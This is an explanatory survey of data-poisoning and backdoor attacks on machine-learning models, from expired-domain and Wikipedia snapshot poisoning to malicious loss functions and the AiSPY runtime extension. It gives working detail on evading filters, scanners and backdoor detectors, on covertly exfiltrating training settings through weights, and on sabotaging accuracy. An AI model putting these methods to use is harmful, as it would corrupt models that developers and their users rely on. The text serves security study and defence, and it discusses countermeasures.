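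The attack works only if people still download these datasets. To measure how often they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing. They counted a download only if a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the dataset's files on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for those files. By this strict count, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads across all the datasets. This is a rare measurement of how many victims one placement could reach, although a download doesn't always lead to a trained model.

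The buyer of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, which stays in the index. Carlini and colleagues therefore selected images by their captions. To make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they took 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples and replaced each with that picture. They did this only in their own copy of LAION-400M, using images on domains that were for sale, and trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. The attack worked for six of ten targets. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and about 90% of the attempts succeeded. Each target required replacing only 0.00025% of the dataset. They trained one model on all the poisoned images together, so the success rates are rough.

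They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M they found one domain that had changed both its owner and its images, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no case in LAION-400M.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and offers regular snapshots instead, so developers train on those. If a malicious edit is on the page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if volunteers later revert it on the live site, and reaches everyone who trains on the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, because the attacker makes the edit just before the program copies the page.

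The attacker therefore has to know when the program will copy a given article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes worked through the articles in numerical order, at a similar speed each time, and the whole job took nearly a day. The delay from the start of one snapshot thus predicts the delay in the next:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

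Here t_i is when the program copies article i, t_0 is when the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the previous snapshot. Wikipedia publishes the start times but not the time for each article, which the researchers could estimate from the edits that had made it into the previous snapshot. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best reconstruction of the true time.

An edit fails if it comes too late for the copy, or so early that someone reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues combined their errors in predicting when each article would be copied with 18 months of data on reversions, about 32% of which took more than an hour. Without making any edits, they estimated that well-timed ones would have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate uses cautious timing assumptions and allows only one attempt per article, but it leaves out the blocks and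 rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising Wikipedia on that scale. For an attacker who cares about a few articles, the 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds.

Wikipedias in other languages were often easier to poison than the English one. Of 35 examined, 22 had higher poisoning rates, and the median was 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

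### Defences for indexes and snapshots

Maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The download program computes the hash of each image it receives and discards the image if the hash differs from the published one.

Harmless changes to an image also break the hash match. CC-3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original exactly. Websites often resize and re-encode images, so a developer who requires matching hashes loses about two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but attackers can craft a poisoned image that matches one.

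Six of the datasets now come with hashes of the image contents: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Checking is still optional, and three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes at all. PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

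A reviewer for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the work, objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. The reply seems fair, since many developers will leave a defence switched off if it discards most of their data.

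Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order when making a snapshot. If copying takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. It would protect fewer if attackers kept restoring their edits from new accounts. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

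Neither kind of defence works well for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor checks the pages. Developers could instead trust an image's caption only when many unrelated sites agree on it, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. How to apply such a rule, though, depends on what the developer uses the data for.

### Comments on ordinary websites

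Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. In Dolma 3, the open collection behind the Olmo 3 models, it supplies 0.067% of the documents, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore considered an attacker who posts automated comments on many ordinary websites, much as spammers and propagandists already do. This attacker owns none of the sites and doesn't know which ones a developer will use.

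Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that content placed on the web ends up in a final training set. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the content has passed the stage before:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

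P(captured) is the chance that the comment survives when software extracts a page's main text. To estimate it, the researchers replaced real comments in their copies of the pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The program kept 71.9% of the pairs.

P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like kept 28.8% of the pages, English filters kept 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together that leaves 5.5%. The full calculation is

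0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument.

An attacker who wants n documents in the final set has to try about n / P(include) pages. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. The attacker needs about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, comments to actually appear on a page. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting, and they are probably right.

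The true number of attempts is probably higher, for several reasons. The 3.4% covers every page with a comment section, including those that require an account. In another count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they fared the same as the others, the 190,000 attempts would become more than 800,000. Websites may also block automated posts in ways that don't show in a saved page. The researchers tested posting only on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, because live tests could have harmed real sites. The estimate also doesn't include the chance that a crawler returns after the comment appears, because Common Crawl had already fetched all the sampled pages.

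The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments, in which the poisoned documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens and all taught one response to one trigger. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37.5 words would have the same effect.

The attacker can do little to get a comment past the filters, since they judge whole pages and the comment is usually a small part of the page. Graf and colleagues had a language model reword comments over several rounds, with feedback on whether they had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

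### Why advertisements failed

Anyone can also buy space through an advertising network, which places the ad on thousands of sites whose owners never see it beforehand. But HALFLIFE estimates that such an ad has essentially no chance of being included in a training set.

Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, but ads from these networks load only when the scripts run. Of more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

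Some crawlers do run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of all slots held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page around it. Another 5.6% contained text within the page itself. None of that text came from an advertiser; it was either a list of suggested topics generated by Google or stray program code. Browsers and ad networks isolate ads for security reasons unrelated to AI, so the protection this gives training data is accidental.

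### What synthetic rewriting removes

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects four kinds of poison. They inserted each kind into pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the text one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Share that survived |
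|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's text after a trigger | an exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | the trigger phrase | 6.7% |
| False preference, no trigger | the claim that one company is better | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroys almost anything that depends on exact wording. The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but without the trigger phrase they no longer create a backdoor. A claim in ordinary English usually survives, because a good paraphrase preserves its meaning. Developers who rewrite their web data would therefore probably remove most of the fixed-trigger poison that looks most reusable, but keep most of the propaganda. This applies only to the text they rewrite, and many developers also train on the original pages.

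### Training on the comments

Graf and colleagues trained their own model to see what effect such comments have. They wrote 60 short exchanges favouring Citroen over Renault, 60 favouring Boeing over Airbus and 60 favouring Pfizer over Moderna. They repeated 40 exchanges from each set in the training data and kept the other 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model assigned to a statement favouring the attacker's company with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the names swapped.

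They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model, training it further on example conversations that contained no poison. Models trained without poison preferred the attacker's company in 51% to 57% of cases, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure at the lowest and highest poisoning rates, averaged over the three pairs.

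| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison worked on models of every size. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, larger models were affected more, perhaps because they also trained on more text. At that rate, the smallest model saw about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000. This explanation would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

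Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A rise of two or three points on a test with 20 questions per pair is a small effect. One less conspicuous format, poison without speaker labels, worked well before tuning, but at 1.3 billion parameters its effect was gone afterwards (−0.3 points).

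At about 50 tokens each, 520,000 tokens would be some 10,000 comments in the final training set. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to get that many included. The inclusion estimate and the training results are each reasonably solid, but together they don't yet show that a campaign of realistic size could noticeably change a finished chatbot. The largest model tested was also very small by current standards.

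### One crawl, different filters

An inclusion probability applies only to a particular combination of placement and pipeline. Graf and colleagues calculated theirs using only Dolma 3's filters, and say that other pipelines may give different results. Two companies that download the same crawl start with the same poisoned pages but extract and filter the text differently, so the last two factors in the formula differ.

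Suppose an attacker's comments appear on 6,300 pages in a crawl and every company's software extracts about 4,500 of them. A company using the Dolma 3 filters keeps 5.5%, or about 250. One with stricter filters keeps 2%, or 90, which is fewer than the 100 that were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. One with more lenient filters keeps 20%, or 900, and one that removes all comments before filtering keeps none. The attacker usually can't find out how each company processes its pages.

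Poisoned pages that get into one company's training set are more likely to get into others, because companies' pipelines for Common Crawl data are so alike. A larger campaign would improve the attacker's odds with most companies, but moderators and data cleaners would notice it more easily. An attacker can estimate the odds beforehand when developers publish their whole pipeline, as Olmo 3's developers do.

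Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspect. These measures would discard some of the useful writing in discussion threads. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. WordPress runs on about 85% of the pages with comments, so better default settings there would help considerably. The risk is greatest for developers working in languages with little text online, because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the text they can collect.

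### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, an open campaign to get website owners to poison AI training data. Futurism reported that month that the campaign's website says machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

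The Poison Fountain initiative supplies links to a practically endless stream of faulty material, mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Website owners hide the links in their pages, where AI crawlers will follow them. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the organisers drew on research showing that poisoning attacks are practical. In this precomputed attack, the group prepares the material and volunteers place the links, targeting whichever companies crawl their sites. At the launch, Futurism noted that nobody knew how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the material.

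Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked samples of Poison Fountain code by hand and found invented facts, misused software interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them. When they ran the code through the public filters for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters check a file's form but not whether the program is correct.

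Zhang and colleagues also examined crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. The filters for web text removed most of this output, but one trivial change of punctuation raised the share that survived from 16.4% to 91.9%. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, including output from tarpits and a poisoning service. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a released training set.

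So material of this kind gets into crawls, and filters often let it through. These figures describe only the data, not whether any model has been harmed. The 564 documents aren't comparable to Souly and colleagues' 250, because Poison Fountain's errors vary and have no trigger. Its aim of making models generally worse is closer to the damage that Halder and colleagues studied, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. A few hundred documents are a tiny share of Common Crawl. The campaign also seems small so far. Of 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI that Zhang and colleagues identified, only 151 concerned data poisoning.

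### Poisoning what a chatbot looks up

Some of the best-known stories about poisoned training data describe a different problem. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (February 2026) quotes Thomas Germain of the BBC, who spent 20 minutes writing a false article for a personal website, titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

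A day is too short for a crawler to collect a page and for several companies to train and release new models on it. The chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web as they answered, and passed its text to the model along with the question. When some of them suggested that the article might be a joke, Germain added a line saying it was not satire. For a while they then seemed to take it more seriously, a change too quick to have come from training on the edited page.

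A page that chatbots look up can mislead models trained long before it was written, but only while the page stays online and keeps its search ranking. A page in the training data affects only models trained after someone collected it, and deleting it from the web doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Hashes and training-data filters don't protect against Germain's article, so the developer needs better ways to choose and check sources when the chatbot answers.

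Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* compared the stunt to a search-ranking trick and noted that hardly anybody searches for the subject, so the article had little competition. The same is probably true of a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which an online group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A crawler may later archive such pages, and new models may be trained on them. In the training data they would be a few documents among billions, whereas a search for hot-dog-eating journalists puts Germain's article at the top.

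## Malicious training software that adapts to each victim

Malicious code runs inside the victim's training process, where it can measure things its author had no way of knowing. By contrast, an attacker who poisons a web page can't change the copy a crawler has already collected, so they have to get everything right in advance.

An attacker who wants a model to learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy has to balance the two goals, and the best balance depends on the victim's model and data. Blind backdoors, which date from 2020, solve this problem with a malicious loss function. An attacker who wants to make a few poisoned images more effective has to know the size of the training set. AiSPY, the runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues published in July 2026, addresses this by counting poisoned images as they pass through memory.

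### A second task hidden in the loss

The optimiser, the code that updates the weights, reduces whatever loss it receives, so anyone who controls the loss function can teach the model an extra behaviour without changing the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) used this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* to put backdoors into models trained on clean data.

They chose this code for practical reasons. Large machine-learning projects contain many loss functions and take contributions from dozens of people. In the three most popular repositories for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary with hardware and random choices. Malicious code can also reach organisations that data poisoning can't. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in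 *Deep Learning Backdoors* that many companies train on private data on their own premises, where outsiders can't add examples. Those companies generally still use public code.

The malicious function first computes the ordinary loss for a batch. Then it copies the inputs, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the labels the attacker wants. It runs the model on these copies and computes a second loss, which is low when the model responds to the trigger as intended. An optional third loss is low when a particular backdoor detector would find nothing wrong. The function returns a weighted sum:

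ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m* + α₂ℓ_ev

Here ℓ_m is the loss for the main task, ℓ_m* the loss for the backdoor and ℓ_ev the loss for evading detection. The three α values are their weights. The victim's optimiser minimises ℓ_blind as it would any other loss. Nothing else in the training code changes, and the triggered copies exist only in memory, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal them.

### Finding the balance during training

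The main task conflicts with the backdoor because they require different answers for the same triggered picture. If the backdoor's weight, α₁, is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. If it is too large, clean accuracy falls and the victim may notice. An attacker who trains the model can try several settings and keep the best, but a blind attacker never sees a result and can't change the code once the victim has it.

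Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code choose the weights itself, using an existing method called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It computes the gradient of each loss separately, then finds the α values that minimise

‖α₀∇ℓ_m + α₁∇ℓ_m* + α₂∇ℓ_ev‖²

where no α is negative and they add up to 1. The answer is the shortest vector that any such mixture of the gradients can produce. If its length isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers all the losses at once.

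Suppose, for example, that the gradient of the main loss is (2, 0) and the gradient of the backdoor loss is (0, 1). MGDA sets the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the mixture (0.4, 0.8), and a small step then lowers both losses by the same amount. With equal weights, the main loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss. The weights MGDA sets change as the gradients change. The code can recompute them during training or reuse earlier values to save time.

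The malicious function can compute gradients but can't apply them to the model, because it has no access to the optimiser. Instead, the victim's optimiser updates the model using whatever loss the function returns.

The comparison of MGDA with fixed weights used a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers, a simplified version of reading amounts on cheques. One trigger made the model add the two digits and another made it multiply them, so it read 73 as 10 or 21.

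| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct sums | Correct products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 9.59% | 0.99% |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.48% | 93.13% | 94.03% |
| Weights from MGDA | 96.04% | 95.17% | 95.47% |

(The model without a backdoor gets some sums right because a single-digit number such as 07 is already the sum of its digits.)

The paper's text gives MGDA's advantage in clean accuracy as 3% or more, but its table shows only 1.6 points. Equal weights, which can be chosen without seeing the victim's data, did nearly as well. On a task this simple, a blind attack would probably have worked without any balancing. MGDA is more useful as a safeguard, since the attacker can't check in advance whether guessed weights will suit a particular victim.

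### What the author has to know

An attacker writing a blind backdoor has to know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but doesn't need the training data itself, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) or the finished model.

The kind of data matters because the trigger has to stand out. White pixels, for example, make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. The architecture matters because many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running statistics about each batch, and a batch in which every image has the same label can distort those statistics. The attack code can check whether the model has such layers and, if so, add the trigger to only part of the batch. The attacker therefore has to anticipate such layers, but does not need to know whether a given victim's model has them.

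One experiment required more knowledge than this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave a model that counts the faces in a photograph a hidden ability to identify four particular people whenever a certain pixel was switched off. To train this ability, the malicious code had to determine which of the four appeared in each training photograph, either from metadata or by running its own classifier. An attacker would therefore have to choose the people in advance and hope that the victim's data included enough pictures of them. The model identified them with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% without the backdoor, and its accuracy at counting faces fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

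### Results on images and text

The largest tests used ImageNet and an 18-layer network, ResNet18. The backdoor made the model classify any image with the trigger as a hen.

| Training | Trigger | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
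| Fine-tuning | single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | toy Android figure | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |

The code drew green and yellow rectangles on the training images as a crude stand-in for the toy. The researchers then photographed the real toy at a zoo to test the backdoor. So an attacker can program a rough drawing of an object and later use the object itself as the trigger.

For text, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative. The malicious code replaced a random part of some reviews with "Ed Wood", the name of a director reputed to be the worst of all time, and labelled those reviews positive. The finished model classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% without the attack. Accuracy on unaltered reviews barely fell, from 91.4% to 91.3%.

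This backdoor doesn't need an attacker to activate it. Real reviewers had already written that even Ed Wood would have made a better film, and the model classified such reviews as positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that similar backdoors could affect software that screens CVs or detects abusive comments. Anyone who happened to mention the right name would then benefit, even if they had never heard of the attack.

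### The cost of the attack and how to detect it

The extra losses take time and memory. Each affected batch needs one more run of the model and two more gradient calculations. The code can reduce this overhead by waiting until training has nearly converged, which it can detect when the loss curve flattens. Another version changed only 10% of the batches and replaced half of the inputs in each. With this version, the review classifier's clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack.

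A victim might notice that training is unusually slow, but only if they know how long it should take on that hardware with those settings. Few users of public code know this.

The researchers also tested three existing defences on the ImageNet model. One searches for small patterns that make the model change its answer on every image, another looks for regions of an image that dominate the model's decision, and the third limits the influence of unusual training examples. None of them stopped the attack, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. The third defence did stop ordinary data poisoning in the same set-up, when 1% of the data was poisoned. It relies on poisoned examples being rare, whereas the malicious loss function can affect every batch.

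These defences were also designed for people who don't trust their data or who let somebody else train the model. A company that trains its own model on its own data therefore has little reason to run them.

One alternative that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss is certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input can't change the model's answer. This protects against a trigger of a few pixels, but not against triggers such as a toy in the scene or a name in a review. It can also stop a model from noticing small changes that matter, such as a stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

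They propose their own defence, a trusted computational graph, which records every operation between the input and the loss. The malicious function changes this graph by running the model again on the triggered copies. An expert would check the graph of the honest code once and sign it. The software would then compare the actual graph with the signed one at every training step, because a backdoor can work even if the code inserts it only occasionally. The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss function and can't tamper with the signed graph. Under those assumptions, they knew of no efficient way around it that would keep the model accurate. Careful reading of the source code would also find the attack.

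### AiSPY and the marked image

The runtime is below the training code. An extension there doesn't have to change the loss function, so reading the training script or checking its computational graph would probably not reveal it.

AiSPY's backdoor attack also needs someone outside the runtime. This person, whom Rahaman and colleagues call the coordinating attacker, puts one or more poisoned images into data that the victim will collect. The extension recognises those images during training and makes them count for more. The two sides, who can be the same person, exchange a secret once beforehand and don't need to communicate again.

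The secret is the seed of a pseudorandom number generator. The attacker uses it to produce a carrier c, a faint pattern of positive and negative values that covers the whole image and looks like noise. The attacker then adds this carrier to an image that already has the trigger and the wrong label:

X_poison = X_b + a·c

X_b is the image with the trigger, and a is a small number that keeps the carrier faint. The extension generates the same carrier from the same seed and gives every incoming image X a score:

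score(X) = ⟨X, c⟩ / ‖c‖²

The numerator is an inner product, which multiplies each pixel by the carrier's value at that position and adds up the results. In an ordinary image, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the score is close to zero. In a marked image, the embedded carrier matches the reference carrier at every position, so the score is close to a. Spread-spectrum radio uses the same principle to pick a weak signal out of noise.

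A simpler mark, such as a flag hidden in the last digit of certain pixel values, would usually be lost because victims tend to crop images, vary their colours and rescale their values before training. After that processing, the extension recognised fewer than 20% of images with the simple flag, but 92% to 96% of those with the carrier.

When the extension finds a marked image, it first subtracts the carrier, because the model might otherwise learn the carrier as the trigger instead of the one the attacker plans to use. It then inserts the image into many later batches and scales up their gradients, within the range that clean batches produce, so that each insertion changes the weights more.

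Because of this division of labour, the extension doesn't contain the trigger. The attacker can use a visible patch, a subtle distortion or something invented later without updating any installed copy, and a defender who takes the extension apart won't learn what the trigger is. The disadvantage is that the same victim has to install the extension and collect the marked image. A crawler may also miss the image, or a filter may remove it, as with any other poisoned data.

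### How the extension sets its own strength

Rahaman and colleagues describe the combined effect of replay and scaling as an effective poisoning rate:

p_eff = p₀ × k × s

p₀ is the original share of poisoned images, k the number of replays and s the gradient scaling. They aim for an effective rate of 20%, which was enough for a reliable backdoor in all their settings. For a single image, they give the calculation as 0.02% × 200 × 5 = 20%.

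An attacker who doesn't know the size of the dataset can't fix k in advance. In the paper's design, the extension spends the first epoch (one pass through the training data) counting marked images. It also reads the size of the dataset from the software that loads it. From these it gets p₀, and then it sets

k = 20% / (p₀ × s)

and starts replaying in the second epoch. A larger dataset makes p₀ smaller, so k rises to compensate. This is the clearest case of an attack that calibrates itself, since the same extension would choose a different k for each victim.

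One image is 0.02% of 5,000 images, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, but only 0.002% of the full training set of 50,000. The paper doesn't say which total its 0.02% figure uses. Its description of the extension reading the dataset's size suggests the full set, but elsewhere it equates 50 samples with 1% of the data used in the main attack, which implies a total of 5,000.

One image replayed 200 times at five times its normal strength counts as 1,000 images, which is 20% of 5,000 but only 2% of 50,000. If the denominator is the whole dataset, the formula gives 2,000 replays rather than 200. The mismatch doesn't change the measured success rates, but it obscures how much amplification a backdoor needs. The 0.02% figure also can't apply to the other two datasets the researchers used, because one image is a different share of those by either measure.

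Detection errors could also distort the calibration. The accuracy, precision and recall reported in the published test of the carrier imply that about 40% of the test images were marked and that the extension wrongly flagged around 1% of the unmarked ones. At that rate, it would flag more than 400 clean images in CIFAR-10 alongside the single marked one, so it would overestimate p₀ and choose far too few replays. The main one-image experiments used 200 replays and a scaling of 5, so they are better evidence for the amplification than for the automatic calibration.

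### Success with and without the extension

The researchers tested two existing triggers on ResNet-18. One is a small white square, as in BadNets, and the other, WaNet, slightly warps the whole image. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Trigger | One image, alone | One image, with AiSPY | 0.5% poisoned, alone | 0.5% poisoned, with AiSPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
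| CIFAR-10 | white square | 0.3% | 97.2% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | warp | 3.2% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | white square | 0.2% | 94.7% | 0.7% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | warp | 1.2% | 96.1% | 8.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | white square | 0.1% | 92.9% | 0.7% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | warp | 1.2% | 92.0% | 6.6% | 95.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, one image is enough for more than 97% on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 results support that, though the results on the other two are still very high. Two more architectures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, gave between 90% and 97% with one image. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2% in the tests that reported it.

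The low figures without the extension partly reflect the choice of triggers. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using only 20 altered images and no malicious software. An attacker who can place 20 images may therefore have little need for AiSPY. It makes the biggest difference when only one or two altered images reach the training data, or when the attacker wants a trigger that models don't learn easily.

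Rahaman and colleagues first ran these attacks as Python scripts and then built the extension into ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running and training models. With the white square, the success rates from one image were 97.1%, 94.8% and 92.8%, the same as in matching runs of the script. The match shows that the attack works inside a real runtime, but the runtime test isn't an independent repetition, because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same seed, data order and poisoned images. The runtime test also covered only the fine-tuning of a model that had already learned its task from clean data.

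The extension added less than a millisecond per batch for detection. Storing images for replay took 2.4 MB of memory for the CIFAR datasets and 120 MB for ImageNet.

### What scanners found

Several kinds of defence failed to detect the attack. Two filters that look for unusual training data found at least 96% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 when 2.5% or more of the set was poisoned. They found essentially none when only 0.5% of the set or a single image was poisoned, because so few examples don't form a group that stands out.

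None of five standard malware tools classified the extension's files as malware. The researchers found no rule for malicious runtime extensions in the public rule sets they checked, so they conclude that the test reveals a gap in the rules and little about how well the tools detect the malware they were designed to catch. A detector trained on simple statistics, such as the timing and average activity of each layer, did no better than chance, though it had only 300 recorded runs to learn from.

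The signed computational graph that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed would be hard to apply at this level. Runtimes merge and rearrange operations for speed, and the result depends on the software version, the settings and the chip, so no standard copy exists for comparison. A valid code signature would show who published an extension but not what it does in memory. Rahaman and colleagues suggest limiting which numbers each extension can read or change, and repeating a sample of training steps on separate software to see whether the results agree, but they haven't built these controls. The controls could raise false alarms, because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones and uncompromised runtimes also differ slightly in their results.

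### Stealing settings and other uses

An attacker with the same position in the runtime can steal information such as training settings, which companies often keep secret because finding good ones takes a lot of computing time. An exhaustive search for Llama-2-7B would take about 20 days on the researchers' two graphics processors, whereas an extension can read the chosen settings almost immediately.

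Getting the settings out without opening a suspicious network connection is harder, so AiSPY hides them in the model. If the company publishes its weights, the extension makes tiny changes to the weights that encode the settings in 14 bits, with each bit spread over 1,024 weights. Someone with the shared secret recovered every bit in all 57 runs, and the models' perplexity changed by at most 0.0024. Fourteen bits are enough because the two sides agree beforehand on a short list of possible values for each setting.

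If the company offers only a chatbot, the extension adds question-and-answer pairs at the end of training, each linking an odd question to an ordinary word that stands for one setting. The attacker later recovered all the settings with nine questions. Five more epochs of clean fine-tuning did not remove these answers, but ten began to remove them.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (April 2026) applies self-adjusting code to the victim's data instead. Earlier attacks of this kind usually distributed a model with specially prepared weights and relied on it to memorise secrets during ordinary fine-tuning, which works poorly for rare random strings such as passwords. The newer attack puts all the malicious logic in the code that defines the model, so the weights need no preparation. The code detects such strings as they appear during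 fine-tuning and trains the model to reveal them, character by character, in response to a trigger.

AiSPY can also do damage without an outside partner. One version slightly reduces a model's accuracy by adding noise to the gradients late in training. The extension recognises this stage from the shrinking gradients and adjusts the noise to their size. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 2.9 points, which a developer could easily put down to bad luck or poor settings. However, the experiments used different thresholds and noise levels for different combinations. This attack is therefore less automatic than it appears, because an attacker who knew nothing about the victim would have to choose one rule for all of them.

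In another version, the extension monitors the last three epochs of training to find the weights that matter most, and the attacker later flips the signs of 25 of them. This cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 89.0% to 0.5%. An earlier method, which chooses the weights from a single batch at the time of the attack, cut it only to 50.3%. Monitoring the training made the attack more effective, but the attacker also needs a way to change the deployed model's weights.

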